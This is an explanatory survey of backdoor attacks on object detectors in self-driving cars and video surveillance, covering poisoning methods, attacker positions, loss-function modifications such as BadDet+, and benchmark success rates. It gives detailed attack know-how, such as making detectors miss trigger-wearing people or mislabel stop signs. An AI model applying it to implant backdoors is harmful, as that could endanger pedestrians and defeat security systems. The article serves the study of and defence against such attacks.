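# Backdoor attacks on object detectors in autonomous driving and video surveillance

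## What object detectors do and how a backdoor gets into one

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds and labels every object of interest in an image. Self-driving cars use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs in camera images, and surveillance systems use them to find people and cars in video. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in the network during training. The network works normally until a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, comes into view. It then fails in a way the attacker chose, such as missing a pedestrian or reporting a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A detector gives many answers per image, each with a position, which changes both what an attacker can aim for and how researchers can measure an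 attack's success.

### From candidate boxes to detections

For each object, a detector outputs a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The annotations it learns from also give a box and a class, but no score. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which named the standard types of attack on detectors, represents each annotated object as a class followed by the coordinates of two opposite corners of its box. An annotation is therefore a short row of numbers, and a person with access to the file can delete the row, change its class, or add a row for an object that does not exist.

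A detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with class scores, and then reduces them to a final list. Most of the candidates cover background or crowd around the same few objects. One version of the recent detector in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) outputs 8,400 candidates per image. To decide which of them are duplicates, a detector needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap.

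The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match. If the error is 20 pixels, the shared area falls to 2,000, the combined area grows to 6,000, and the IoU is 0.33. The detector's box still covers half of the true box but does not count as a match.

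Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this measure to remove duplicate boxes. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it strongly, and repeats this with the candidates that remain. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the same detector, describes deletion as setting a candidate's score to zero when its IoU with the highest-scoring box reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the highest-scoring box is correctly placed, NMS would delete the candidate that was 10 pixels off but keep the one that was 20 pixels off as a second "pedestrian". If NMS runs separately for each class, two boxes with different labels can also remain on a single object.

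Evaluators score a detector by comparing its detections with the annotations. A detection is correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the annotated box reaches the threshold. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. Chan and colleagues use mAP at an IoU of 0.5. Results on COCO, a public benchmark of annotated everyday photographs, usually also average over stricter thresholds, which makes them lower. On that scale the YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5, and *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) presents the first real-time detector to pass 60. Because mAP averages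 over a test set, a detector with a backdoor can still score well if no test image contains the trigger.

Detectors come in three broad designs. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object, then classify and refine each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and FCOS save time by skipping the proposals and predicting boxes and classes together across the whole image. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR, predict a set of objects using a fixed number of "queries". Training matches each real object to exactly one query, and the design does not need NMS. The distinction between designs has recently become less clear, as the default version of YOLO26 also drops NMS and outputs at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues, who work for the company that makes YOLO26, note that most YOLO models still depend on NMS and call YOLO the most widely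 deployed family of real-time detectors in industry.

### What makes a failure a backdoor

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor as a hidden association that an adversary implants in a model. The model works as it should on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a sticker, a faint change spread over many pixels, an everyday object such as a pair of glasses, or a particular arrangement of objects.

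The most common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes some of the training images, adds the trigger to them and, in the simplest version, changes their annotations to the desired wrong answer. The share of altered images is the poisoning rate. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over the whole set. A rule that ties the trigger to the wrong answer reduces the errors on the altered images, and it costs almost nothing on the others because the trigger does not appear there. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, put the attacker's problem as a sum to minimise:

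$$R_s(D_t - D_s) + \lambda_1 R_b(D_s) + \lambda_2 R_p(D_s)$$

*D<sub>t</sub>* is the training set, and *D<sub>s</sub>* is the part of it that the attacker alters. The first term is the error rate on untouched images, which must stay low or the user will reject the model. The second is the rate at which triggered images fail to produce the output the attacker wants. The third is the chance that a person or a program notices the altered images. The two λ's set how much weight the attacker gives to each concern.

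Li and colleagues wrote this for classifiers, where the second term is easy to define because the triggered picture either gets the attacker's label or does not. For a detector, someone has to decide what counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) may be a share of triggered objects, of images or of video frames, which are different quantities. For example, if a detector misses a man in nine frames out of ten, the system may still catch him from the one frame in which it detects him.

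Adversarial patches, which people often confuse with backdoors, are printed patterns that make a detector fail without any tampering with its training. The attacker takes a normally trained model and uses a computer to search for a pattern that has this effect. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) stress that the pattern depends on the model under attack, so the attacker can't freely choose how it looks, and it tends to be conspicuous. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first and trains the model to react to it. Ma, Li and colleagues used a T-shirt from an online shop that cost about $3.50. But NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the data the model receives in use. On a street, controlling the data in use means that someone has to bring the trigger in front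 of the camera.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, also expect backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers fix adversarial examples, which they compare to bugs in a model that nobody sabotaged. They argue that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties specially, and a backdoor adds one more property to recognise.

### The failures an attacker can choose

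NIST's definition of backdoor poisoning includes only one outcome, the misclassification of inputs that contain the trigger, but a detector can also fail in other ways.

In a disappearance attack, the detector misses an object that carries the trigger or stands beside it. Ma and colleagues imagine a company uniform as the trigger. A self-driving car with the backdoor will fail to detect staff wearing the uniform and may drive into them. In surveillance, the wearer is more likely to be the attacker, who puts on a certain shirt to walk past a camera undetected. Some disappearance attacks work on a single victim class, such as "person", and others on any object with the trigger. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out that most detectors can already indicate that no object is present, either with an explicit background class or with low scores for every class. They therefore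 treat a disappearance as a misclassification of the object as background.

A misclassification attack leaves the box in place and changes the label from the victim class to a target class the attacker chose. The regional form affects only the object near the trigger. A sticker on a stop sign can make the detector label it a speed-limit sign, and in an example from Chan and colleagues, a security system classifies an intruder's car as a person with permission to enter. In the global form, one trigger somewhere in the picture relabels every object in it. If a car's detector suddenly labeled everything on the highway as a person, the car would brake at once.

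Generation attacks make the detector report an object that isn't there. Chan and colleagues give the example of a trigger on the road surface that the detector reports as a person, so the car brakes for no reason and causes a crash. At a guarded site, false detections of intruders could set off alarms so often that the staff stop responding.

In a whole-scene attack, one trigger disrupts detections across the entire image. *DETOUR* (2026) cites an earlier physical attack by Zhang and colleagues that causes either false positives or "detection blindness". Dunnett and colleagues, who list the same work, call these "sponge" and "blinding" backdoors and note that an ordinary basketball can serve as the trigger. With a blinded detector, a car would fail to detect any other road users, and a security guard would see a video feed with no detections marked. Global misclassification also affects the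 whole image, but the boxes stay in the right places and only the labels are wrong.

All of these consequences are hypothetical. A detector is one part of a larger system, and a tracker, a second sensor or a human operator may catch its mistake before anyone is harmed.

### Three positions for the attacker

How much an attacker can do depends on which stage of the detector's development they can access. Li and colleagues distinguish three cases, and most experimental studies fit one of them.

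| Position | What the attacker can change | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training data or annotations | Images, annotations or both | The choice of model, the training procedure, the finished weights and their use; the user can also inspect the data |
| Provider of outsourced training | Data, annotations, training settings, the loss function and the final weights | The network's architecture, which the user specified; a private test set; any later repair of the model |
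| Publisher of pretrained weights | All of that, and the architecture too | Further training on the user's own data, and the processing of images before they reach the model |

The data supplier is the weakest of the three, since the user can in principle inspect everything it supplies. However, Ma and colleagues remark that annotating and auditing detection data is tedious, which an attacker can exploit. The supplier is weaker still if it can alter images but someone else annotates them. NIST calls this restriction a limit on labels, and attacks under it are called clean-label poisoning. Chan and colleagues assume a data supplier without this restriction, who can change both images and annotations but has no access to training.

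Gu and colleagues describe how outsourced training works. The user sends the trainer a training set and a specification of the network, receives the weights, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a test set the trainer has never seen. The trainer can change any part of the training process. Dunnett and colleagues use this freedom to change the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, by adding a penalty whenever the model confidently gives a triggered object its true class. They assume an attacker who controls the training as well as the data partly because they found that poisoned data alone does not reliably implant a consistent backdoor in a detector.

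An attacker who publishes a model's weights has the most control over the initial training but less control over what happens later. Users commonly fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on their own images, and the backdoor has to keep working afterwards.

Li and colleagues note that the positions are nested, in that a training provider or a publisher can do anything a data supplier can, but not vice versa. A high success rate that depends on a modified loss function is therefore no evidence that someone who only contributes photographs could achieve the same. A few routes fall outside the scheme, such as tampered software packages, which Ma and colleagues mention, and flipping single bits in the memory that holds the weights, which Abbasi and colleagues cover. How exposed real supply chains are to these attacks is a separate empirical question.

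### BadNets and the composite attack

The paper that introduced backdoors to deep learning included an attack on an object detector. Gu and colleagues first experimented on handwritten digits, then used a Faster R-CNN and 8,612 annotated images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They used the annotated boxes to locate each sign and size the trigger, but the boxes did not show the angle at which to draw it. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one model per trigger.

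The three models classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained model, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored models would pass validation. But on clean speed-limit signs, the class used for the false labels, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the model with the bomb trigger, and by four to five points in the other two. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop. For the physical test, Gu and colleagues took a single photograph of a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

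Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who publishes a backdoored model for others to adapt. They took a model that had learned to give triggered US signs a random wrong label, kept its early layers and retrained the last ones on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while the trigger made a difference of only 2.5 points for a model without the backdoor. The backdoor had survived retraining, but it lowered accuracy without steering the answer to any particular class. When they amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger twentyfold before retraining, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

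Three years later Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, replaced the sticker with a combination of objects the detector already recognizes. In the main example, the detector labels a person holding an umbrella overhead as a traffic light. An umbrella elsewhere in the picture has no effect. They trained the backdoor into a YOLOv3 model using 836 real COCO photographs of people under umbrellas alongside 115,532 normal images. The model's mAP on clean images fell from 0.568 to 0.566. On triggered images the attack scored 0.769, and a second attack, which made the detector label a person walking a dog as a stop sign, scored 0.75. They call these figures success rates, but both are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, measured against the attacker's labels, so 0.769 does not mean that the attack worked on 77% of people under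 umbrellas. A few of their own photographs also triggered the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues did not test whether their trigger could change the labels of other objects in the scene. They reasoned that a detector classifies each object independently, so adding objects to an image cannot affect the rest. Two years later, Chan and colleagues defined the global misclassification attack, in which a trigger does change the labels of other objects.

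Ma and colleagues observed that both of these early attacks aimed at misclassification. They wanted to make the detector miss people entirely, which they expected to be harder because a detector proposes many boxes for one object and the attacker has to suppress them all.

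## Why the design of detectors makes their backdoors different

A backdoor in an image classifier has to control only one label. Gu and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier, and one version of their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in each case the network classified at least 99.9% of triggered images as the attacker's chosen digit. The trigger was always in the same place, each image held one object, and no other part of the output had to stay correct.

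A detector outputs a list whose length varies from image to image. To hide one pedestrian, a backdoor must ensure that no entry combines the class "person", a box that highly overlaps that pedestrian and a score above the cut-off. The other entries should stay unchanged.

Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect detectors to be harder to backdoor. The network has to learn how the trigger relates to several objects in different places, and a detector such as Faster R-CNN consists of several sub-networks. Gu and colleagues had already seen a hint of the first problem. In their digit network, some filters in the first layer responded only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign detector, only groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer. They suspect that the network had to learn to recognize the sticker gradually, over many layers, because signs and the stickers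 on them appear at many sizes and angles.

### Every candidate box has to fall

Suppose a detector produces three candidate boxes around one person, with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and reports anything above 0.5. The boxes overlap strongly, so NMS keeps the first and deletes the other two. If a trigger lowers the first score to 0.10, NMS keeps the 0.85 box instead, and the detector still reports the person. If the second score also falls below 0.5, the detector reports the third box. The detector misses the person only if all three scores fall to 0.5 or below.

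The task gets harder with more candidates. If a backdoor suppressed each box 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would remove all three boxes 73% of the time, but all of twenty boxes only 12% of the time. Real candidates are far from independent, because boxes crowded around one person cover mostly the same pixels. The true figure for twenty would therefore be between 12% and 90%.

Researchers working on adversarial patches ran into the same problem. *ShapeShifter* (2018), one such attack on Faster R-CNN, optimises its pattern against the classifications in all the region proposals at once. To save computing time, it uses only the proposals that survive NMS and holds them fixed during each optimisation step. Ma and colleagues cite this line of work to support their expectation that making an object disappear is harder than getting it mislabelled.

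A generation attack is easier than a disappearance attack because it needs only one candidate above the cut-off. Chan and colleagues got success rates above 95% for generation with a trigger 9 pixels wide, while their disappearance attack reached only 55% to 80%, even with a 29-pixel trigger and twice the poisoning rate. They suggest that a network learns what a trigger looks like more easily than it learns to cancel a person's features when the trigger is present.

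### Tying the trigger to one object

Attackers usually want to affect one object without affecting its neighbours, and the network has to learn that limit from the training data. Ma and colleagues filmed volunteers in the blue trigger T-shirt next to others in black or yellow shirts with the same cartoon bear. They then drew boxes around everyone except the person in blue.

*TransCAB* (2022), a follow-up with the same shirt, includes a test without this information. Its poisoned images look harmless at full size, and the person in the trigger shirt appears only when the training software shrinks them. Normally the annotations of the other objects still fit the shrunken image, but the test paired each hidden image with a random photograph, so the boxes landed in arbitrary places. YOLOv4 still missed the person in the blue shirt, but it also missed other people in the same frames and often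 the bicycles too. The same mismatched images had a success rate of almost zero when the aim was to relabel the wearer as a dining table, because a wrong label, unlike a disappearance, needs a box in the right place.

### Why relabelling often leaves two detections

An attacker might use relabelled images to train a detector to report a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. For such a sign, the detector might produce two boxes in nearly the same position, one labelled "speed limit" with a score of 0.90 and another labelled "stop" with a score of 0.70. If NMS treated all classes together, it would delete the stop box because of its lower score. If it runs class by class, it compares only boxes with the same label, so both survive and the car receives the correct label along with the false one.

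Some detectors, such as FCOS and YOLO, score each class independently, so a single box can produce both labels, for example with scores of 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.70 for "stop". In Faster R-CNN, the scores of each box sum to one, so only one can exceed a cut-off of 0.5, and the second label has to come from a neighbouring box.

The usual ASR for misclassification hides this because it counts an attack as successful whenever the target class appears, even if the detector also reports the correct class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class. When they ran the relabelling attack of Chan and colleagues on FCOS with COCO images, the ASR was 99% and the TDR was 76%, so about three in four triggered objects had both labels. If a car's planning software acts on any stop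 sign the detector reports, an attack with these rates would usually fail to make the car drive through one.

NMS can't be the whole explanation, because DINO, a transformer detector that needs no NMS, still found the true class on 58% of relabelled COCO objects. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in training. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several predictions to each real object, which spreads the training signal over all of them and leaves some that still favour the true class. In their account, DINO and YOLOv5 match one prediction to each object, which concentrates the signal there. This fits their traffic-sign results with triggers in fixed positions, where the TDR was 86% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for DINO, but not the COCO results, where DINO kept the true label more often than Faster R-CNN did (58% against 45%). Dunnett and colleagues also point to the loss function. YOLOv5's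 loss penalises even a modest score for the wrong class, while the loss in DINO and FCOS gives less weight to examples the model already handles well.

### Disappearance as misclassification into "background"

Dunnett and colleagues treat a disappearance as a misclassification into "background" because both attacks must first remove every confident prediction of the true class that overlaps the triggered object. The only difference is that an attack that changes the object's class must also replace those predictions with one of another class.

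Deleting an object's annotation makes training treat the object as background, but Dunnett and colleagues think the effect is too diluted for deletion alone to work, because nearly all of a detector's candidates cover background anyway. If 20 candidates out of 8,400 lie on the triggered person, they make up 0.24% of the total and contribute correspondingly little to the training signal.

*TransCAB* starts from the same imbalance but reaches the opposite conclusion for one-stage detectors. Most of their training examples are background, so many will contain the unannotated person, which should make disappearance easier to plant than a wrong label. The paper's experiments support this: 20 poisoned images out of 14,041 were enough to make YOLOv4 miss a person wearing the trigger shirt more than 80% of the time, while causing a wrong label took more poisoned images. Dunnett and colleagues found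 disappearance harder in their tests, which placed a coloured square at most 24 pixels wide on objects of every class. The imbalance alone therefore doesn't settle which attack is easier, and the choice of trigger and victim class may matter more.

Their remedy, BadDet+, is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{P} = \sum_{i,j} -\log\left[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\right]$$

The sum covers every pair of a triggered object *i* and a predicted box *j* whose IoU is above a set threshold. Here *z* is box *j*'s raw score for the object's true class, and *σ* converts a raw score into a number between 0 and 1. The parameter *τ* sets the confidence level at which the penalty becomes noticeable. If *τ* is zero, the penalty for each box is −log(1 − score), using the natural logarithm.

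The confident box in the earlier example, with a score of 0.92, has a penalty of −log 0.08, or 2.53. An unconfident box with a score of 0.05 has a penalty of −log 0.95, or 0.05. The total penalty for the three boxes around the person is 2.53 + 1.90 + 0.92 = 5.34. Lowering only the first score to 0.05 still leaves a total of 2.86. The total approaches zero only when all three scores are low, as they must be for the person to disappear. The downward push on each raw score equals *σ*(*z* − *τ*), which is 0.92 for the confident box and 0.05 for the unconfident one, so training pushes hardest on the boxes that would still reveal the person. For detectors like Faster R-CNN, whose scores sum to one, Dunnett and colleagues replace the raw score with the log-odds of the true class against all the others.

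The full loss is the ordinary detection loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight *λ*. The penalty only suppresses the true class, while the ordinary loss, computed on the altered annotations, trains the detector to predict the target class or background instead. With the penalty, the disappearance attack succeeded on more than 96% of triggered COCO objects in each of the three detectors tested. But the attacker must control training, because the training code has to distinguish triggered objects from the rest and compute the penalty.

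Dunnett and colleagues also offer a theoretical analysis, which they describe as lightweight and meant to build intuition. They hold the feature extractor fixed and assume that the final layer is linear, so that a raw score is a weighted sum of the features *h*. The penalty then changes the true-class score on triggered objects at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{trigger}] = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(z-\tau)\,\lVert h\rVert^2 \mid \text{trigger}\right]$$

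The right-hand side is always negative, so the penalty keeps lowering the score. Near a well-trained clean model, the gradient of the ordinary loss is small and does little to counteract the penalty. In a detector whose scores sum to one, lowering the log-odds of the true class by 3 makes every other class about 20 times more probable relative to the true class.

To show that clean images are unaffected, they assume that a triggered object's features are its normal features plus a trigger part, which is absent without the trigger and uncorrelated with the normal features. Under this assumption, the penalty changes the weights only along the trigger part, so clean scores stay the same to a first approximation. They also show that the backdoor works wherever the trigger is placed and whatever its size, provided that the network responds to a pattern in roughly the same way wherever it appears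 and that the training images vary the trigger's position and size.

Assuming a separate trigger part comes close to assuming the stealth that has to be proved. In the rate formula, the push runs along the whole feature vector, including the person's own features, so the clean training images have to undo some of the damage. In practice they did not undo all of it, and DINO's mAP on clean COCO images fell from 50.4 to 44.4, although FCOS and Faster R-CNN lost only about one point each.

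### Why Faster R-CNN resisted the T-shirt

Ma and colleagues planted their T-shirt backdoor with about 500 poisoned frames, roughly 3% of the training set. The one-stage detectors YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet then missed the wearer in nearly every frame of most test videos. With the same poisoning, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in an average of 14% of frames over 16 videos, and in nine of those videos the rate was below 5%. Two videos from the entrance to an underground car park had rates of 89% and 81%, and without them the average would be about 4%. These two results suggest that Faster R-CNN had learned something about the shirt, but it apparently reacted erratically, because the rate was only 5% in a third video from the same entrance.

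They attribute this to how Faster R-CNN chooses its training examples. Its first stage, the region proposal network, starts from thousands of preset boxes called anchors and learns which ones hold an object. An anchor is a positive example if its IoU with an annotated object is above 0.7, and it can serve as a negative example if its IoU is below 0.3. Because negatives are plentiful, the software draws only enough of them at random to bring the total to about 256 examples. Deleting the wearer's annotation turns the anchors on that person into negatives, but few of them end up in the sample. If 20 of 10,000 negative anchors lie on the wearer and the software draws 250, it will pick one of the 20 on average every second time it processes the image. An annotated person, by contrast, supplies positive examples nearly every time.

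The second stage also samples its examples. *Bootstrapping Face Detection with Hard Negative Examples* (2016) describes the usual rule, which draws background regions at random until there are three for every region with an object. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, took its background only from regions whose highest IoU with an annotated object lay between 0.1 and 0.5. Because of the lower limit, a region around an unannotated person that overlaps no annotated object is never used as a background example, since its IoU is zero. Keeping this limit in Faster R-CNN would make it even harder to attack by deleting annotations.

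If sampling is the reason, it should not protect against wrong labels, because a relabelled person is still a positive example. *TransCAB* supports this. With only 20 poisoned images, Faster R-CNN labelled the wearer as a dining table about 93% of the time, and in this case YOLOv4 and CenterNet needed more poisoned images.

To overcome the resistance, Ma and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they made a copy of each poisoned image with the wearer covered by a plain block of colour, and added a loss term that trained the feature extractor to give the same features for both versions, as if the person were not there. Second, they annotated the wearer correctly, let the software select the anchors that matched the annotation, and flipped those anchors from positive to negative, so that training used the wearer as an example of background every time. The average ASR rose from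 14% to 94%, and the mAP on clean images stayed at 79.8. They report the two changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fixing the sampling.

The attacker therefore needed to control training, and Ma and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone cannot plant such a backdoor in a two-stage detector. But Chan and colleagues had done it with poisoned data alone. Their disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 67% of people in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 classes, and on 80% in COCO. It succeeded less often on YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, with 55% in PASCAL VOC and 57% in COCO.

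The most obvious difference is the poisoning rate, which was 20% for Chan and colleagues and about 3% for Ma and colleagues. Chan and colleagues found that the rate heavily influences success. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) reports the same for another disappearance attack on Faster R-CNN, though higher rates also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. But when Chan and colleagues attacked sheep instead of people, they poisoned 1% of the images and still made 37% of the sheep disappear. Sheep are rare in the training data, so that 1% may have included a large share of them.

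The triggers also differed. Chan and colleagues stamped the same chessboard pattern into every image, in training and in testing, which is easier to learn than a T-shirt that creases, turns and changes with the light. But the one-stage detectors learned the shirt from the same footage, so a difficult trigger can't explain the low figure for Faster R-CNN unless that detector's sampling made the shirt even harder to learn.

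How attack success is measured probably matters least. Chan and colleagues counted a person as gone once the score fell below 0.5, so a box at 0.49 would have counted as a successful attack. But the vanished boxes had average scores below 0.22, and fewer than 5% of people vanished when the researchers showed the trigger to a clean model. Ma and colleagues counted frames instead of objects, and their criterion was lenient too, since a box in the wrong place (an IoU below 0.5) also counted as a miss.

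Later tests by Dunnett and colleagues suggest that neither the stamped trigger nor the number of stages determines whether a detector resists deleted annotations. They stamped squares on objects of all classes and deleted the objects' annotations. Faster R-CNN then missed 40% of the triggered objects in COCO but only about 4% of triggered traffic signs. FCOS, a one-stage detector, missed slightly fewer of the objects in COCO (35%) but far more of the signs (59%). The evidence supports a narrower claim than that of Ma and colleagues: Faster R-CNN can resist deleted annotations, especially when few are deleted, but how well depends heavily on the dataset and the objects under attack.

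### Parts of a detector that a classifier lacks

*ODPure* (2026) attributes the wider range of attacks on detectors to the fact that they both classify and locate objects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, argue that earlier attacks made little use of this dual role because they came from work on classifiers and targeted only the part of the detector that assigns classes. Their whole-scene attack changes the loss function rather than the annotations, so it too requires control of training.

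A backdoor can target the objectness score, a detector's estimate of how likely a region is to contain an object of any kind. Raising this score across the image produces many false detections, and lowering it makes the detector treat the whole scene as background. In a two-stage detector, the region proposal network computes this score in the first stage. The second stage classifies only the regions it receives, so if the first stage proposes no region around a pedestrian, even a perfect classifier can't recover the detection.

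A backdoor can defeat NMS through box regression, the part of the detector that sets the position and size of each box. In the earlier example of two pedestrian boxes 10 pixels apart, the IoU was 0.6 and NMS deleted one of them. If the backdoor halves the width of both boxes around their centres, they share 1,000 square pixels out of 3,000, the IoU drops to 0.33, and NMS keeps both.

Enough surviving boxes can also slow the detector down. If NMS compares every pair of boxes, its running time grows with the square of the number of boxes, not factorially as Zhang and colleagues state. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs, and 8,400 boxes make about 35 million. Detectors without NMS, such as the default version of YOLO26, avoid this weakness, though a backdoor can still alter their scores and box positions.

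The extra parts also complicate defence. Many defences for classifiers assume one label per image, whereas a search for a trigger in a detector has to cover where it might sit and which objects it might affect. But the candidate boxes can reveal a backdoor even on clean images. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that the mix of classes among a backdoored detector's candidates on such images differs from the mix in its training data. Misclassification attacks made the target class more frequent among the candidates, and disappearance attacks made the victim class rarer.

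## Benchmark experiments with altered labels

Researchers usually study these attacks by poisoning a public dataset of annotated photographs, training a detector on it and counting its failures on test images with the same trigger pasted in. Chan and colleagues established this approach in 2022 with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. Their trigger was a small chessboard blended into the image at 50% opacity. "Person" was the victim class in the disappearance attack and the target class in the other three attacks.

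| Attack | Size and place of the trigger | Change to the annotations | Poisoning rate (images) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 9 pixels, anywhere in the image | Add a "person" box of 30 × 60 pixels centred on the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
| Regional misclassification | 29 pixels, in the top left corner of every object that is not a person | Relabel these objects "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
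| Global misclassification | 49 pixels, once, in the top left corner of the image | Relabel every object "person" | 30% | 47–76% |
| Disappearance | 29 pixels, in the top left corner of every person's box | Delete all "person" boxes | 20% | 55–80% |

Each range covers both detectors on both datasets, but the definition of ASR depends on the attack. For generation, it is the share of triggers on which the detector reported a person. For the two misclassification attacks, it is the share of other objects that the detector labelled as people, and for disappearance, it is the share of people the detector no longer reported. A detection counted only if its score and IoU were both above 0.5.

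### Why generation is easiest

The generation attack worked almost every time, with the smallest trigger and the fewest poisoned images. It needs only one candidate box to score above the cut-off. The altered annotations also make it an ordinary detection task, because they put a "person" box 30 pixels wide and 60 tall around every chessboard. The detector learns to treat the chessboard as another kind of person, which is easy because its pattern and size never change. The invented people had average scores above 0.95. The other attacks have to override the features of a real object, which the detector keeps learning to recognise from the clean images.

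*ODPure*, which repeated versions of these attacks before testing a defence, also found generation to be the easiest attack on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv5 with VOC images, however, generation succeeded only 65% of the time, compared with 96.5% for disappearance. Its success rate rose to 97% when a Poké Ball sticker replaced the usual trigger, so the weak result was probably due more to the trigger than to the type of attack.

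Global misclassification is the most surprising of the four attacks, because a chessboard in the corner of a photograph changed the labels of objects elsewhere in it. Chan and colleagues found it harder than the regional attack and attributed this to the distance between the trigger and the objects. They write that the global attack always has the lower ASR, but in their results table both attacks have an ASR of 75.7% for YOLOv3 on VOC.

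They also varied one setting at a time. A trigger blended in at a tenth of full strength still worked for generation and misclassification, and a chessboard only 5 pixels wide was enough for regional misclassification. Pictures of a sun, a watermelon or a Poké Ball worked about as well as the chessboard.

### Hiding objects of any class

The disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues hides objects of one class, whereas *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, by Luo and colleagues, describes an attack meant to hide any object that carries the trigger. They poisoned 5% of the training data by placing a white patch on randomly chosen objects, covering 1% of each object's box, and setting the box's width and height to zero. They left the box's centre and class in the file. They expected this to escape notice because annotators often overlook objects in crowded pictures. That reasoning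 applies better to a missing box than to a box of zero size, which a one-line script would find.

Luo and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO and then put the patch on every object in the test images. The patch alone had little effect. A Faster R-CNN without the backdoor scored an mAP of 37.4 on clean images and 35.2 on patched ones. With the backdoor, it scored 36.9 on clean images and 10.6 on patched ones. Sparse R-CNN fell from 39.0 to 7.7, and TOOD from 41.1 to 13.5. Three other trigger patterns gave similar results. Luo and colleagues took the drop in mAP as evidence that objects had disappeared, but they did not report an ASR.

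### Choosing the effect at run time

These attacks fix the effect before training begins, whereas *AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose it while the detector is in use. The attacker must control training, because a second, very small network learns alongside the detector to produce the triggers. The small network's input is two lists with one entry per class, the first for classes to remove and the second for classes to add. To turn people into buses, the attacker marks "person" in the first list and "bus" in the second.

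The small network converts the lists into a 30×30-pixel pattern. The attack tiles this pattern across the whole image and changes no pixel by more than 5% of its range, so the image looks normal. A single image-sized pattern would work less well, because detectors examine an image region by region and each region would contain only part of the pattern.

Lu and colleagues count 384 possible effects for a detector with VOC's 20 classes and 6,324 for one with COCO's 80 classes. For VOC, the detector learns 21 patterns for removal, 21 for addition, and how they combine, instead of a separate trigger for each effect. They poison half of the images in every training batch, with annotations that match a randomly chosen effect. They also select these images to correct for class imbalance, since VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses.

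On VOC, the backdoored Faster R-CNN missed 97.5% of objects when the attacker targeted all classes for removal and 86% of objects in the chosen class when the attacker targeted only one. It relabelled one chosen class as another 81% of the time. Two older attacks on classifiers, which Lu and colleagues adapted to support many effects, succeeded at relabelling 10% and 33% of the time. Success rates were lower on COCO, where, across three detectors, removal of a chosen class succeeded about 55% of the time and relabelling between 31% and 60%. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

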